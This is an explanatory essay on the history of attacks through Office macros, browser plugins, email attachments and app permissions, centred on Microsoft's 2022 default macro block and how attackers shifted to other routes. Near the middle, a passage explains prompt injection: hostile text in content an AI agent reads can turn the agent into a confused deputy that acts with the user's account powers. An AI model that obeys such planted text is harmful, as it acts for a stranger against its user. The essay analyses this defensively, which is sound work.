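# Did the attack surfaces of macros, browser plugins, email attachments and app permissions ever settle down?

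## Four features that let strangers' content act, and what "settled" could mean

Office macros, browser plugins, email attachments and app permissions are ordinary features of personal computing that let content or code from a stranger act on a user's machine. Attackers have exploited each of them for well over a decade. Software makers responded with warnings, patches and stricter settings, and sometimes removed the feature. How close that work came to being finished is still debatable, and the question is newly relevant now that companies connect language models to mailboxes, browsers and files.

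The four features exist because some software is extensible, which means it runs code or instructions from people other than its maker. A spreadsheet program that runs a customer's own script is one example. Makers build software this way because they cannot foresee everything their customers will need. As a result, the program will sooner or later receive untrusted content, meaning files, pages, messages or code from someone the user has no reason to trust.

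### The four features

A macro is a small program stored inside a document. In Microsoft Office, macros are written in a language called Visual Basic for Applications. People wanted them to automate repetitive office work, such as sorting worksheets alphabetically or unmerging cells, which are typical uses according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *How to protect your organization from malicious macros*. But the language can also reach other files and Windows itself, so a stranger can email someone a working program inside a document. If the macro runs, it has the same permissions on the computer as the reader. Microsoft tells its customers that nobody needs macros to view or edit a file, so the reader seldom gains anything from running one.

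A browser plugin is a separate program that a web browser loads to handle material it cannot handle alone. Outside Internet Explorer, most plugins used NPAPI, an interface that dates from Netscape's browser in the 1990s. According to the Chromium Blog's *Saying Goodbye to Our Old Friend NPAPI* (2013), plugins first brought web video and audio to most people, and 15% of Chrome users launched Silverlight, Microsoft's media plugin, in a single month that year. Hackaday's *NPAPI And The Hot-Pluggable World Wide Web* (2026) still defends plugins, recalling that one from the VLC media player could play every format VLC supported in any browser with NPAPI. The danger was that a web page could hand a file straight to a plugin, and Google's *NPAPI Plugins* warned extension developers in 2009 that plugin code had the full permissions of the current user. Criminals came to rent out exploit kits, software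 that tries a list of known flaws, many of them in plugins, on each visitor to a web page.

An email attachment is a file sent with a message. Two people can exchange any kind of file this way without first agreeing on a shared system, but the same openness lets anyone who knows an address put a file in front of its owner. An attachment does nothing until a program opens it. That program may be Word, which may then run a macro, or a PDF reader with a security flaw, or Windows, if the file is itself a program.

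An app permission is a user's consent for an app to use something beyond its own data, such as the camera, the contact list or the user's location. Browser extensions, small add-ons that change how a browser behaves, work the same way; a user installing one may see a notice that it can read and change data on a particular site. Some extensions need such access to be useful, as a password manager needs to read passwords. The *Extensions Security FAQ* from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, acknowledges that the project could put very little data off limits to every extension. Here the stranger is the app's author, whose code the user has chosen to install. An app that asks for the contact list for a good reason can also send the list to its author.

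### Counting the ways in

A system's attack surface is all the points where an outsider can try to misuse it by feeding it input. NIST's *attack surface* entry, the official US definition, also includes the points where an attacker can take data out. People use the phrase loosely. A 2018 literature review, *attack surface definitions*, found that 71% of the papers it covered neither defined the term nor cited a definition.

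The most influential attempt to measure attack surface as a number came from Microsoft. Michael Howard, a security manager there, had urged developers to install only the features a customer needs in *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface* (Howard, 2003). He then listed 17 Windows features that attackers were likely to use. *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, added three more, which recorded whether Internet Explorer and the mail program Outlook Express would run ActiveX controls (Microsoft's form of browser plugin) and two kinds of script.

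The score is a weighted count of a system's features. A background service scores 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default, plus 0.9 if it runs with administrator powers. Windows NT 4.0 with its web server scored 598.3 as Microsoft shipped it and 395.4 after an administrator followed Microsoft's security checklist. Windows 2000 went from 342.2 to 305.1. Machines locked down this way escaped Code Red, a worm that spread through Microsoft's web server in 2001.

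Howard and colleagues acknowledged the limits of such a score. It adds up different kinds of things, so the separate counts are more useful to an engineer than the total. It can compare two versions of Windows but not Windows with Linux. It also left out files that run automatically or that a user runs by mistake, a large omission for anyone studying email attachments. Jeannette Wing and her student Pratyusa Manadhata later replaced the hand-picked list with a more general rule, which weighs the damage an attacker could do through each way into a system against the effort of reaching it.

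For understanding the four features, the score is less useful than the pattern Howard and colleagues found behind most worms and viruses. An attacker sends a program disguised as data inside a carrier, an ordinary program on the victim's machine unpacks it, and an interpreter runs it. On this account, turning off macros removes one interpreter, and blocking attachments keeps the disguised program away from all of them.

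Their worked example also shows why it helps to speak of a route, meaning one way of reaching a victim. In February 2002 Microsoft patched a flaw in the Windows component that displays web pages. The browser and the mail program both relied on that component, so an attacker could reach the flaw through a web page or an email. Closing one route would have left the other open, but the patch dealt with both.

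### Flaws and feature abuse

A patch can do that only where there is a mistake to correct. Howard and colleagues define a vulnerability by comparing two sets of behaviour, everything a system can actually do and everything its designers intended it to do:

Vul = Beh(Actual) − Beh(Intend)

A flaw is anything a program does that its designers didn't intend. Suppose they intended it to reject any input longer than 512 characters, but a programmer forgot the check. Whatever the program does with a longer input is then a flaw, and a patch that adds the check fixes it.

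Feature abuse is the misuse of something that works as its designers intended. A macro that deletes files uses the same commands as one that tidies them up, so there is nothing to patch. Chromium makes this distinction in its rules for bug reports. An extension that reads a user's data without the right permission has exposed a security bug, but one that has permission is "working as intended", even if its author means to steal the data. Protection then has to come from elsewhere, such as reviews in the extension store or a more careful user. The distinction is not always clear. Google's store forbids extensions that fetch new code after installation, but the browser cannot fully enforce the ban, because an extension may contain its own interpreter and treat downloaded data as commands.

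### Defaults, sandboxes, labels and borrowed powers

Patches cannot fix feature abuse, so defenders limit what a feature can do or who can use it. The easiest way is to change the default, meaning how the software behaves when nobody has changed its settings. Howard's *Attack Surface* gives a rule of thumb that a feature used by fewer than 80% of customers should ship switched off but be easy to switch on. Microsoft followed this reasoning when it turned off more than 20 services by default in Windows Server 2003.

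Defaults work only as long as people keep them. Howard and colleagues pointed out that turning features off by default doesn't make any one system safer in itself, because its owner can turn them back on, but it makes the world as a whole safer if 95% of owners never do. Whether people keep the default for macros seems to depend on whether they need them. The Dutch NCSC's *Factsheet Office macros* reports that home users leave Office's settings alone, while many organisations loosen them so that legitimate macros will run. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Microsoft Office macro security* rates disabling all macros "very high" for security benefit and "high" for business friction, and rates letting users decide case by case, with no other safeguard, low on both.

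A sandbox is a confined space in which code runs with little power over the rest of the system. It limits the damage when hostile code does run. Chrome did not sandbox NPAPI plugins, which is why Google's warning to developers was so blunt.

Windows attaches a label called the mark of the web to files from the internet, including browser downloads and email attachments. Other programs can check the label, which lets them treat a stranger's spreadsheet differently from a colleague's. Office relies on it for the macro block that Microsoft introduced in 2022. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* notes that the label survives only on drives with Windows' NTFS file system and that a user who trusts a file can remove it.

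The last idea is the oldest. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators let it write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the place for debugging output, and the compiler, using its own permission to write there, overwrote the records.

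The code contained no mistakes. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer and the operators, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. Checking file names would not have helped much, since customers sometimes had good reasons to write to other directories and the list of sensitive files kept growing. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and carry the right to use it. A customer with no token for the billing file could not have pointed the compiler at it. "Confused deputy" has come to mean a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate powers on their behalf when they lack those powers themselves.

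The idea now also applies to AI agents, which are language models connected to tools so that they can read content and take actions for a user. An agent might read incoming mail, look things up on the web and send replies from the user's own account. Prompt injection is text in the content an agent reads that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. It makes the agent a confused deputy that follows a stranger's instruction using the power of the user's account, because models have no fully reliable way to tell instructions apart from the content they read.

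### Three meanings of "settled"

People who say that macros or plugins are a solved problem may mean different things. A route is settled by volume when attacks that use it fall and stay low. It is settled by cost when defenders can stop spending on it, which is easiest to imagine when the feature no longer exists, as with Adobe's Flash plugin. A change settles matters by total harm when harm falls across all routes combined. The first and third meanings differ because of displacement, in which attackers who find one route closed may move to another.

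As an illustration, staff at an invented firm receive malicious documents and links every week, and in year 2 the firm blocks macros in files from the internet.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks through macro documents | 40 | 6 | 4 |
| Successful attacks through fake login pages | 10 | 30 | 42 |
| Successful attacks by other routes | 10 | 15 | 16 |
| All successful attacks | 60 | 51 | 62 |
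| Spending on macro defences | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The macro route is settled by volume, since successful macro attacks fell by nine tenths and stayed down. It is not settled by cost, because the firm still pays for a scanner and for someone to approve the finance department's macros, and the attackers might come back if it stopped. If every attack is equally harmful, the firm is slightly worse off overall than when it started. Someone who looked only at year 2 would have reported a success, because the attackers had not finished moving to other routes.

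The third meaning has a complication, because a block can prevent attacks even when harm does not fall. Suppose that similar firms which kept macros went from 60 successful attacks to 90 over the same three years, because crime was growing everywhere. Then the block prevented 28 attacks at this firm in year 3, even though the firm's total rose. Detecting such an effect takes a comparison group, which real records rarely provide.

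Conversely, harm can stay low despite many attempts, for example if attackers keep sending millions of malicious attachments but filters stop nearly all of them.

### Who does the counting

Most of the figures on these four features come from security companies and platform owners. Security companies have data only on their own customers, who are more likely to be businesses with a security budget than households or small shops. Platform owners have data on more people, but only on their own platform. Google's figure for Silverlight, for example, covers only Chrome users. Security companies sell defences, so they gain when a threat looks large, while platform owners gain when their own fixes look effective. A fall that both report therefore deserves more trust than a fall that only one reports.

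The unit matters as much as the source. Many reports count messages or campaigns (batches of messages that analysts attribute to one sender and one purpose). A campaign may consist of ten emails or ten million, and neither unit measures the number of victims. A company that counts the same way for years can show reasonably well whether one route is rising or falling, which bears on settlement by volume, but its figures are much less useful for estimating total harm. Police forces and insurers come closer to counting losses, but they seldom report whether the first step was a macro, a link or a stolen password.

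## Three answers to whether hardening pays off once

People disagree about what hardening does, so better figures alone would not settle the argument. Some believe that a well-chosen default stops a kind of attack for good, with little further work. Others believe that defenders will always have to keep working, since attackers adapt and software keeps changing. A third group thinks attacks on a dangerous feature die down only when its maker removes it or its platform disappears. Few people hold any of these views without qualification, and one article by IBM's security researchers supports two of them.

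### A good default keeps paying

The idea goes back at least to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. They credited this principle to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser.

They reasoned that a faulty rule for granting access tends to shut out somebody who should get in and who soon complains, while a faulty rule for forbidding access tends to let somebody in, which may go unnoticed in ordinary use. Designers of a large system will also fail to think carefully about some parts of it, and refusing access is safer where they have not. Teachers still use the passage. Levchenko (2017), in *CSE 127*, showed students at the University of California, San Diego, the original page.

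Spam from early 2023 shows how a single restriction can keep stopping new attacks. IBM reports that several criminal groups began sending malicious files for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, and mostly stopped after March, probably because Microsoft moved to block dangerous files embedded in them. A mail filter that permitted only a short list of file types would have stopped these attachments from the first day, while one that blocked a list of forbidden types would have let them through until somebody updated the list.

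Governments now give similar advice. In *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partners from twelve other countries asked makers to ship software that is "secure by default". Such software resists common attacks out of the box at no extra charge, much as new cars come with seatbelts. Makers often publish a hardening guide, which lists the settings customers should tighten. CISA and its partners want them to publish a loosening guide instead, which explains the risk of relaxing each setting. Customers who never read the guide would then be protected instead of exposed.

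CISA and its partners also claimed that makers who build security in from the start can break "the vicious cycle of constantly creating and applying fixes" and will spend less on maintenance and patches in the long term. They conceded that products designed this way will still have flaws, but argued that a large share of flaws come from a small number of root causes, so removing one cause prevents many flaws at once.

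The best evidence for this view is the Office macro block. IBM counted 93% less spam carrying macro documents in 2023 than in the year before, and its researchers concluded that such a change can "practically shut down" a route of attack. Microsoft changed a single setting, which protected even people who had never heard of macros.

An earlier default for macros did not last as well. Roddie (2019), also writing for IBM, described a surge of macro malware in 2006 that quickly died down as developers added protections such as disabling macros by default. Macro attacks came back in the mid-2010s. A defender of defaults can fairly reply that the old setting was weak because users could turn macros back on with a click or two, but this narrows the claim to defaults that users cannot easily undo. Makers can undo defaults too. The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default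 block* (2022) noted that Microsoft briefly reversed its new block in July 2022 after some customers complained.

Refusing access can also be dangerous, as it would be if a car's brake ignored the driver after a failed security check. Massacci argued in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security* that Saltzer and Schroeder's principles may no longer be enough for connected devices, cars and planes. Offices have a milder version of the problem, since the mail filter with the short list of permitted types would have to permit PDFs. IBM saw spammers move to PDFs and links in 2023, probably because companies cannot block things their staff use all day. Strict refusal seems to work best where legitimate use is rare.

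### Security is a recurring cost

In *The Process of Security*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2000) gave this view its slogan, "Security is a process, not a product." He supported it with a list of problems that should have been solved by then. The security community had known since the 1960s that a program which accepts more input than it has room for can let an attacker take control. The Morris worm exploited that mistake in 1988. Ten years later, the same mistake was still behind more than two thirds of the year's advisories from CERT, a US centre that published warnings about security flaws.

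Schneier was pessimistic about the future because software was becoming more complex. He advised companies to manage risk as other industries do. Card companies lost $10 billion a year to fraud in the United States and stayed in business because they could estimate their losses and plan for them. He said companies should likewise limit their users' privileges, install patches, watch their logs and be ready to recover from a break-in. He also noted that most successful attacks used flaws for which a patch already existed. Later evidence supports this point. IBM found that the flaw spammers exploited most often in documents in 2023 was one Microsoft had patched in November 2017.

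Schneier had an economic explanation for all this. In 2000 customers could not sue a software company over a flaw or tell secure software from insecure software, and they preferred new features. A maker that spent more on security would therefore be slower and more expensive than its rivals and get nothing for it. CISA and its partners made a similar diagnosis in 2023, noting that customers install patches at their own expense, but they were more hopeful. If security expenses keep recurring partly because makers don't pay them, shifting them to makers could reduce them. Schneier's point about complexity is harder to answer this way, because a complex program will have flaws whoever pays for them.

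His examples are mostly software flaws. The argument from adaptation is separate, and would hold even if programmers stopped making mistakes. Its best-known statement is *Crime Finds a Way* (2023), by Proofpoint, an email security company that analyses billions of messages a day. *Crime Finds a Way* describes what criminals did after Microsoft began blocking macros. Groups that had relied on the same predictable methods began switching rapidly between old file types and unfamiliar sequences of attack steps. When one group adopted something new, others copied it within weeks or months. No single technique had replaced macros.

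This is displacement, but it also sounds like what people do after losing a cheap and dependable tool. How much a block achieves depends on how good the attackers' next-best route is. Suppose a gang earns $100 per thousand emails with macro documents and $70 per thousand with links, and pays $50 to send a thousand of either. A macro block cuts its profit from $50 to $20, and it switches to links. A second gang earns the same but pays $80 to send a thousand, so the block would turn its $20 profit into a $10 loss, and it quits. A researcher who studies only the gangs still operating will see the first gang adapt and miss that the second one quit.

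Schneier's slogan has critics within the security profession. According to Errata Security's *Cybersec-cliché* (2013), process cannot make up for deficient products, and under-skilled staff use it to hide their inadequacy. Shostack, in *Security is about outcomes, not about process*, called the slogan half right. He asked whether a security chief would rather report a year with no incidents for reasons nobody understood, or nine thefts of the customer database despite a certified and highly rated security programme. Most people would choose the quiet year. His question is about total harm, and a recurring annual budget doesn't show whether that is high or low.

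### Only removal works

In April 2010 Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, published *Thoughts on Flash*, an open letter explaining why iPhones and iPads would not run Flash, Adobe's plugin for video, animation and games. Jobs wrote that Apple had been working with Adobe to fix Flash's crashes and security problems, but that they had "persisted for several years". He said Apple did not want to make its devices less reliable and less secure by adding Flash.

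Security was only part of one of Jobs's six reasons. He also complained that Adobe alone controlled Flash, that it suited a mouse better than a finger, and that an iPhone's battery lasted up to ten hours playing video but less than five if the phone had to decode the video in software. He said his most important reason was that Apple did not want another company's software between it and app developers. Adobe said that Apple was protecting its App Store.

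Even Flash's security was in dispute. Roselli (2010), in *More Salvos from Apple and Adobe, to No One in Particular*, noticed that both companies cited the security firm Symantec. Jobs said Symantec had found that Flash had one of the worst security records of 2009, while Adobe said Flash had the second-fewest vulnerabilities among the web technologies in Symantec's report. Both claims could be true, because attackers may concentrate on a plugin with few known flaws if nearly everyone has it.

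The browser makers are better sources, because they had run plugins for years and had tried to contain them. Firefox, for example, already had a setting that let users activate a plugin only when they needed it. When Google's Justin Schuh announced the end of NPAPI on the Chromium Blog, he blamed its 1990s design for hangs, crashes, security incidents and needless complexity. Microsoft (2015) explained when it introduced its Edge browser that older extensions such as ActiveX controls ran inside the browser's own process "with no protection at all", so a flaw in one of them could compromise the whole browser. In *A break from the past, part 2* (2015), Microsoft told developers that Edge would not support ActiveX.

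The strongest argument for removal follows from that account. If a design gives third-party code full access to the browser, patching one plugin leaves the next just as powerful. Removal leaves nothing to patch or monitor, so it is the only one of the three answers that promises the attack surface will settle when measured by cost.

Browser makers could remove plugins, though, only because most people could do without them. In the month before Google's announcement, just six NPAPI plugins were used by more than 5% of Chrome's users. Mozilla's *NPAPI Plugins in Firefox* (2015) promised to drop most plugins by the end of 2016 but made an exception for Flash because it was still a common part of most people's web use. Mozilla left plugins out of the new 64-bit Firefox for Windows because nobody yet depended on them there. Every browser maker also pointed to web standards that could now do the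 same work. People still wanted video and games, and browsers began providing them directly. Removing plugins moved these functions from a bad design to a better one, which was less drastic than giving them up.

It also overlaps with the case for strict defaults. CISA and its partners urge software makers to drop insecure old features even when that breaks customers' systems. They also say that ideally the safest choice should be built in, with no security setting to change.

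### What the answers predict for AI agents

People who trust defaults should expect prompt injection to become rare once makers ship agents that cannot act on a stranger's content without specific permission. CISA and its partners wrote in 2023 that their principles apply to all AI systems, though some practices may need to change.

One answer is that attackers will arrive as agents spread, and defenders will always have to keep adjusting. Writing for IBM, Caridi (2025) made roughly this forecast in *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2025 highlights attackers steal, and sell, user identities*, expecting criminals to build specialised tools for attacking AI as more companies adopted it. Caridi also reported that 30% of the cases IBM handled in 2024 involved attackers logging in with someone's identity. An agent that holds its user's logins would be useful to such attackers.

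Those who think only removing a vulnerable feature stops attacks on it should expect the attacks on agents to continue until developers remove agents' ability to act on untrusted content or replace today's models with a different design.

Two writers have compared agents with older software in detail, and both chose operating systems instead of macros or plugins. Second Thoughts' 2025 essay *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* begins with Windows 95, where any program could do anything to any file. Developers relied on that freedom, so Microsoft could not remove it without breaking thousands of programs. Antivirus companies blocked one trick at a time. When they began to look for program files that had grown longer, the Chernobyl virus hid its code in unused gaps inside files. Instead of repairing Windows 95, Microsoft built a separate system, Windows NT, and spent years moving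 customers to it, finishing with Windows XP in the 2000s. It then spent decades fixing other holes.

Hooked on Mnemonics' *Agentic AI Security* (2026) compares language models to early Intel processors running in Real Mode, in which programs, their data and the system's control tables shared the same memory and any instruction could overwrite any of it. The essay argues that language models have a similar weakness because they process trusted instructions and untrusted text as one sequence. It likens today's prompt-injection filters to the pattern-matching antivirus programs that people used before processors and operating systems gained proper boundaries. It predicts that the threats and remedies of computing's past will recur for agents, only faster. It adds that agents already had the trust and the power to act that a worm would need to spread among them, but that too few agents were connected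 to one another.

The two essays disagree about whether a fix can be found. Later Intel processors fixed the problem of Real Mode's shared memory by checking in hardware which program could access which part. Second Thoughts doubts that a similar fix is coming for agents, and warns against its own comparison on this point. In 1995 engineers already knew how to design a secure operating system, and Microsoft's difficulty was moving its customers to one. Nobody knew how to do the same for AI, even in principle. Published defences either severely restricted what an agent could do or made attacks harder without making them impossible.

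That objection matters a great deal. In Windows, patching a permissive design went badly and replacing it went much better, but only the first lesson applies to agents if nobody has a better design for them. It is still possible to severely restrict what an agent may do, which resembles a strict default or a partial removal. Defences that only raise the attacker's effort need repeated work.

### Where the answers part

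The three views disagree on five factual questions, and each question can be tested against at least one case from the history of older software.

1. Does closing a route cut attacks or move them? IBM's macro figures suggest a cut and Proofpoint's account suggests a move, but the two invented gangs show how one block can do both. The useful question is how much of the loss attackers make up elsewhere. Office macros are the best test, because Microsoft's block has a known date.

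2. Can a feature that people still use be made safe? CISA and its partners think existing products can become secure over several rounds of redesign. Jobs had given up on Flash by 2010. Mozilla had not, and five years later was still promising to work with Adobe on its security. Browser plugins went through patching, restriction and removal in turn, so their record can show how far each step got.

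3. Do flaws run out? Schneier thought each new version would bring new insecurities along with its new features. But that is an argument about software that keeps changing. A program that nobody adds to might have a limited stock of flaws, which researchers and attackers would gradually use up. Old code that stayed in service for many years can help to separate these possibilities.

4. Can a channel open to strangers be closed? Saltzer and Schroeder's rule would refuse everything that nobody has specifically permitted. A strict version of the rule would take away the openness that makes email useful. Defenders have had to look for something in between, such as blocking only the kinds of attachment that honest senders seldom use.

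5. Can user consent carry the load? A loosening guide assumes that somebody will read about a risk and weigh it sensibly before accepting it, and CISA and its partners wanted senior executives to make that decision. They also warned that every new setting adds to the mental burden on users. App permissions put the decision on ordinary phone owners, who have to make it quickly and with much less information.

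## Office macros: did blocking them by default cut attacks or move them?

Microsoft's 2022 default block on Office macros both cut attacks and moved them. By the spring of 2023 malicious macro documents had almost disappeared from spam, but many of the gangs that used to send them had switched to links and other kinds of file. It is harder to say how much the gangs lost by switching. Microsoft had spent 27 years trying milder measures, and their record helps explain why the block worked better.

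### Warnings, signatures and a sandbox

Concept, the first macro malware to spread through Word files, appeared in late 1995. *That didn’t last!* (Ducklin, 2022), an article for the security company Sophos, explains how such viruses spread. Word ran certain macros automatically when someone opened a document, and a macro could copy itself into the template that Word applied to every document. After that, any file the user opened or created could carry the virus to the next recipient. Concept did little more than prove that this was possible, and Microsoft called it a "prank macro". Later viruses could spread without the user sharing a file. Melissa, the best known of them, did so in 1999 by mailing itself to people in its victims' address books.

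One of Microsoft's early changes made it harder for macros to copy themselves from the template into clean files. It required no action from users and helped eliminate self-spreading macro viruses. But criminals could still write a malicious document and send it to each victim themselves.

Microsoft's other measures relied on people making good decisions. Office began to show a warning before it ran a macro, and Trend Micro's *Microsoft Rolls Out Office 2016 With Anti-macro Malware Feature* (2016) dates the first default against macros to Office 2003. But readers could override that default, and the document's author could give them a reason to. Ducklin noted that criminals typically added text explaining which button to press, often with an arrow pointing to it.

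Digital signatures let organisations decide for their staff which macros to trust. A developer signs a macro with a certificate, and if the computer already trusts that publisher, Office runs the macro without asking. This suits a company that writes its own macros. Microsoft still recommends signing, and warns that trusting a publisher allows every macro signed with the same certificate to run. But signatures couldn't protect anyone who was still free to enable a stranger's unsigned macro.

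Office 2007 gave Word documents that contain macros their own file type, .docm, while the new standard type, .docx, could not hold macros. This helped security software most. Ducklin recalled that in the 1990s, such software had to run a slow, malware-style scan of every document just to find out whether it contained macros to check. The older .doc type could still hold macros and stayed in use, so a malicious document could still look like any other.

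Office 2010 then added Protected View, a sandbox that lets people read files from the internet with macros turned off. This protected readers by default, but they could still choose to leave the sandbox, and criminals wrote documents that urged them to. Microsoft's *New feature in Office 2016 can block macros and help prevent infection* describes an invented employee, James, who leaves Protected View because a message at the top of a document convinces him he has to.

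### The comeback and the optional block

Macro malware returned in force in 2014. A Proofpoint study, summarised by Information Security Buzz, analysed the malware and criminals' own forums. Until the second half of that year, gangs running large email campaigns had relied overwhelmingly on links. They switched to macros around September because macros were cheap and often worked, not because links had been blocked.

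In March 2016 Microsoft responded with a setting that let administrators block macros in Word, Excel and PowerPoint files from the internet. Users saw a notice with no button to override the block. At the time, 98% of the Office-targeted threats that Microsoft's email protection service detected in companies used macros, though Microsoft cautioned that detections were not necessarily infections. The most common customer request was for the same feature in Office 2013, and Microsoft added it that September (Microsoft, 2016).

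So a block very like the one that made headlines in 2022 had existed for six years, but someone had to turn it on. Ducklin (2022), in *Office macro security*, pointed out that this was easy for a firm with an administrator but hard for home users and small businesses, who would have had to find and edit obscure Windows settings. According to *Block suspicious macros in Office on Windows 10 S*, Microsoft made the block the default on that restricted edition of Windows, but most people used other editions.

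Two figures in IT Brew's *After some block and forth, Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022) suggest that macro attacks were still common while blocking was optional. The security company Netskope reported in February 2022 that 31% of the malware downloads it blocked were malicious Office files. Expel, which monitors companies' networks for intruders, found that 82% of the incidents it classed as leading up to ransomware in early 2022 began with macro documents or zipped JavaScript files. Expel's figure is closer to a measure of harm, but it combines macros with scripts.

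### Announcement, retreat and restart

Microsoft first dealt with an older kind of macro, Excel 4.0 macros (also called XLM or XL4), which are commands typed into spreadsheet cells. Excel has supported them since 1992. According to ThreatDown's *Microsoft is now disabling Excel 4.0 macros by default*, Microsoft told customers in October 2021 that it would disable them by default. Customers on the fastest update schedule began to get the change that month, while companies on the slowest had to wait until July 2022.

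On 7 February 2022 Microsoft announced a similar default for VBA macros in files from the internet. Check Point Research's *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (2022) observed that macros had technically been "blocked by default" already, but users could unblock them with a single click. The new banner replaced that button with a link to an article about the danger. Users could still run the macro if they first removed the mark of the web in the file's properties. Computer Weekly's *MS macro-blocking has forced cyber criminals to innovate* (2023) reported that Proofpoint credited these extra steps with forcing criminals of every size to change how they worked.

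Office makes several checks before it applies the new default. It runs the macros if the file is in a folder that the user or company has listed as trusted, or if a trusted publisher signed them. If neither is true, it follows any policy the company has set. If there is no policy, it runs the macros if the user had already enabled them in that file before the change. Otherwise it blocks them. Companies that had adopted the 2016 policy noticed no difference.

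Customers who test early versions of Office started getting the block on 12 April. In early July one user, Vince Hardwick, couldn't get the new banner to appear, according to The Stack's *Microsoft backtracks block Office macros*, and asked Microsoft why. Microsoft's Angela Robertson replied on 6 July that "a rollback has started" because of feedback, and apologised that it had begun before Microsoft announced it (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Quietly Rolls Back Plan*, 2022). Microsoft later called the rollback temporary and reminded administrators that they could still switch on the older policy.

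Many of the complaints came from organisations that shared documents through cloud services, including Microsoft's SharePoint and OneDrive. Ducklin explained that these organisations thought of the servers as internal but had not configured Windows to treat them that way. The mark of the web records where a file came from, which is only a rough guide to who wrote it, so Office treated colleagues' spreadsheets as if they came from strangers.

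Microsoft restarted the rollout on 20 July 2022, saying it had made its instructions for users and administrators clearer, with examples such as files on SharePoint. The block began reaching ordinary customers on the fastest update schedule on 27 July and those on the slowest in January 2023. Microsoft extended it to Publisher in February 2023 and to Project in August 2024. It has never applied to Office on Macs, phones or the web.

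### What Proofpoint counted

On 28 July 2022, one day after the release resumed, Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) reported that criminals' use of macro attachments had fallen by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022, while campaigns using container files or Windows shortcuts had risen by nearly 175%. Container files, such as ZIP or RAR archives and disk images, hold other files, and shortcuts are small files that launch something else. The figures come from campaigns that Proofpoint's researchers examined by hand.

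Proofpoint's article gives percentages in its text but shows the monthly counts only in charts. The counts below are from Computer Weekly's *Cyber criminals pivot away from macros as Microsoft changes bite* (2022), with Proofpoint's percentages where they exist.

| Campaigns using | October 2021 | June 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VBA macros | just under 70 | about 21 | down about 70% |
| Containers or shortcuts | about 70 | close to 200 | up nearly 175% |
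| Shortcuts alone | fewer than 10 | just over 70 | up 1,675% |

The two sets of figures are consistent. Proofpoint's 66% covers VBA and Excel 4.0 macros combined, which explains why it differs a little from the fall in VBA alone. A 175% rise from 70 campaigns gives about 193, so Computer Weekly's "nearly 200%" looks like a mistake. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Change Tactics for New Post-Macro Era* put the rise at 176%. The percentage rise for shortcuts is very large because they went from only 4 campaigns to 71.

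October 2021 was only a little busier than the average month that year, so using it as the starting point exaggerates the fall only slightly. CISO2CISO (2023) reported that Proofpoint saw more than 700 VBA campaigns in 2021, while Cybersecurity Dive put the figure at almost 700. Both work out to about 58 a month, and June's 21 campaigns were 64% below that average.

The timing is a bigger problem for crediting the block. Proofpoint's figures stop in June 2022, and ordinary customers did not get the VBA block for good until the end of July. Most of the fall happened while most people still had the old button. Sherrod DeGrippo, then Proofpoint's vice-president of threat research, told Computer Weekly that attackers had begun looking for ways around the block as soon as Microsoft announced it, and that the July reversal had no notable effect. That is plausible, since a gang that expects to lose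 its main tool has good reason to test a replacement while the old one still works. The 66% fall is therefore mainly evidence of the announcement's effect, though the Excel 4.0 change, which had already reached many customers, may have helped too.

### Could harm have fallen while campaigns rose?

Taken at face value, the table suggests that criminals more than replaced the VBA campaigns they dropped. VBA campaigns fell by 49, while container and shortcut campaigns rose by about 123, or about two and a half for each one that disappeared.

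Whether harm rose as well depends on how much damage each kind of campaign did. Call the average harm from a VBA campaign *m* and from a container or shortcut campaign *c*. Their combined harm fell if

49*m* > 123*c*

which means that *c* was less than about 0.4*m*. If a typical container campaign did less than two fifths of the damage of a typical macro campaign, the criminals were worse off despite all the extra activity. Adding the Excel 4.0 campaigns, which also declined, would raise that threshold and make it easier for harm to have fallen.

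Proofpoint counted attempts, so its figures can't supply the ratio, and there are reasons to guess in both directions. Containers often required more of the victim, who might have to open the container, open a macro document inside it, and then still enable the macros. On the other hand, security software may not recognise an unfamiliar file type. Proofpoint's *OneNote Documents Increasingly Used to Deliver Malware* (2023) reported that numerous antivirus products had failed to detect several early malicious OneNote files. A new route may be most dangerous in its first few weeks, before defenders catch up.

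The hand-sorting could also have inflated the rise in containers somewhat. Researchers who expect criminals to abandon macros will look out for whatever replaces them, and may pick up small experiments that they would have ignored a year earlier. The sorting explains the fall in macros less convincingly, because every researcher already knew how to recognise them.

### The fall lasted

Later figures are better evidence of the block's effect because they cover the period when people had it. Proofpoint found that campaigns using either kind of macro fell by about two thirds during 2022. CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft’s decision to block macros* (2023) reports that macros "barely made an appearance" in Proofpoint's data for the first three months of 2023. IBM (2024) counted emails instead of campaigns and found the 93% drop in VBA spam for 2023, with close to no activity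 after late March.

Email counts can be dominated by one very busy sender. Proofpoint's *The Human Factor 2023* (2023) attributed the large spikes in macro messages during 2022 to Emotet, a malware network whose operators sent over 25 million messages that year, about twice as many as the next group. Emotet was also involved in IBM's last notable sightings of macro spam, so some of IBM's 93% may reflect one gang going quiet. Campaign counts are less sensitive to a single sender. Two companies with different customers and different units both found macros almost gone, which is strong evidence that Microsoft settled this route by volume, at least through 2023.

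### The replacements wore out faster

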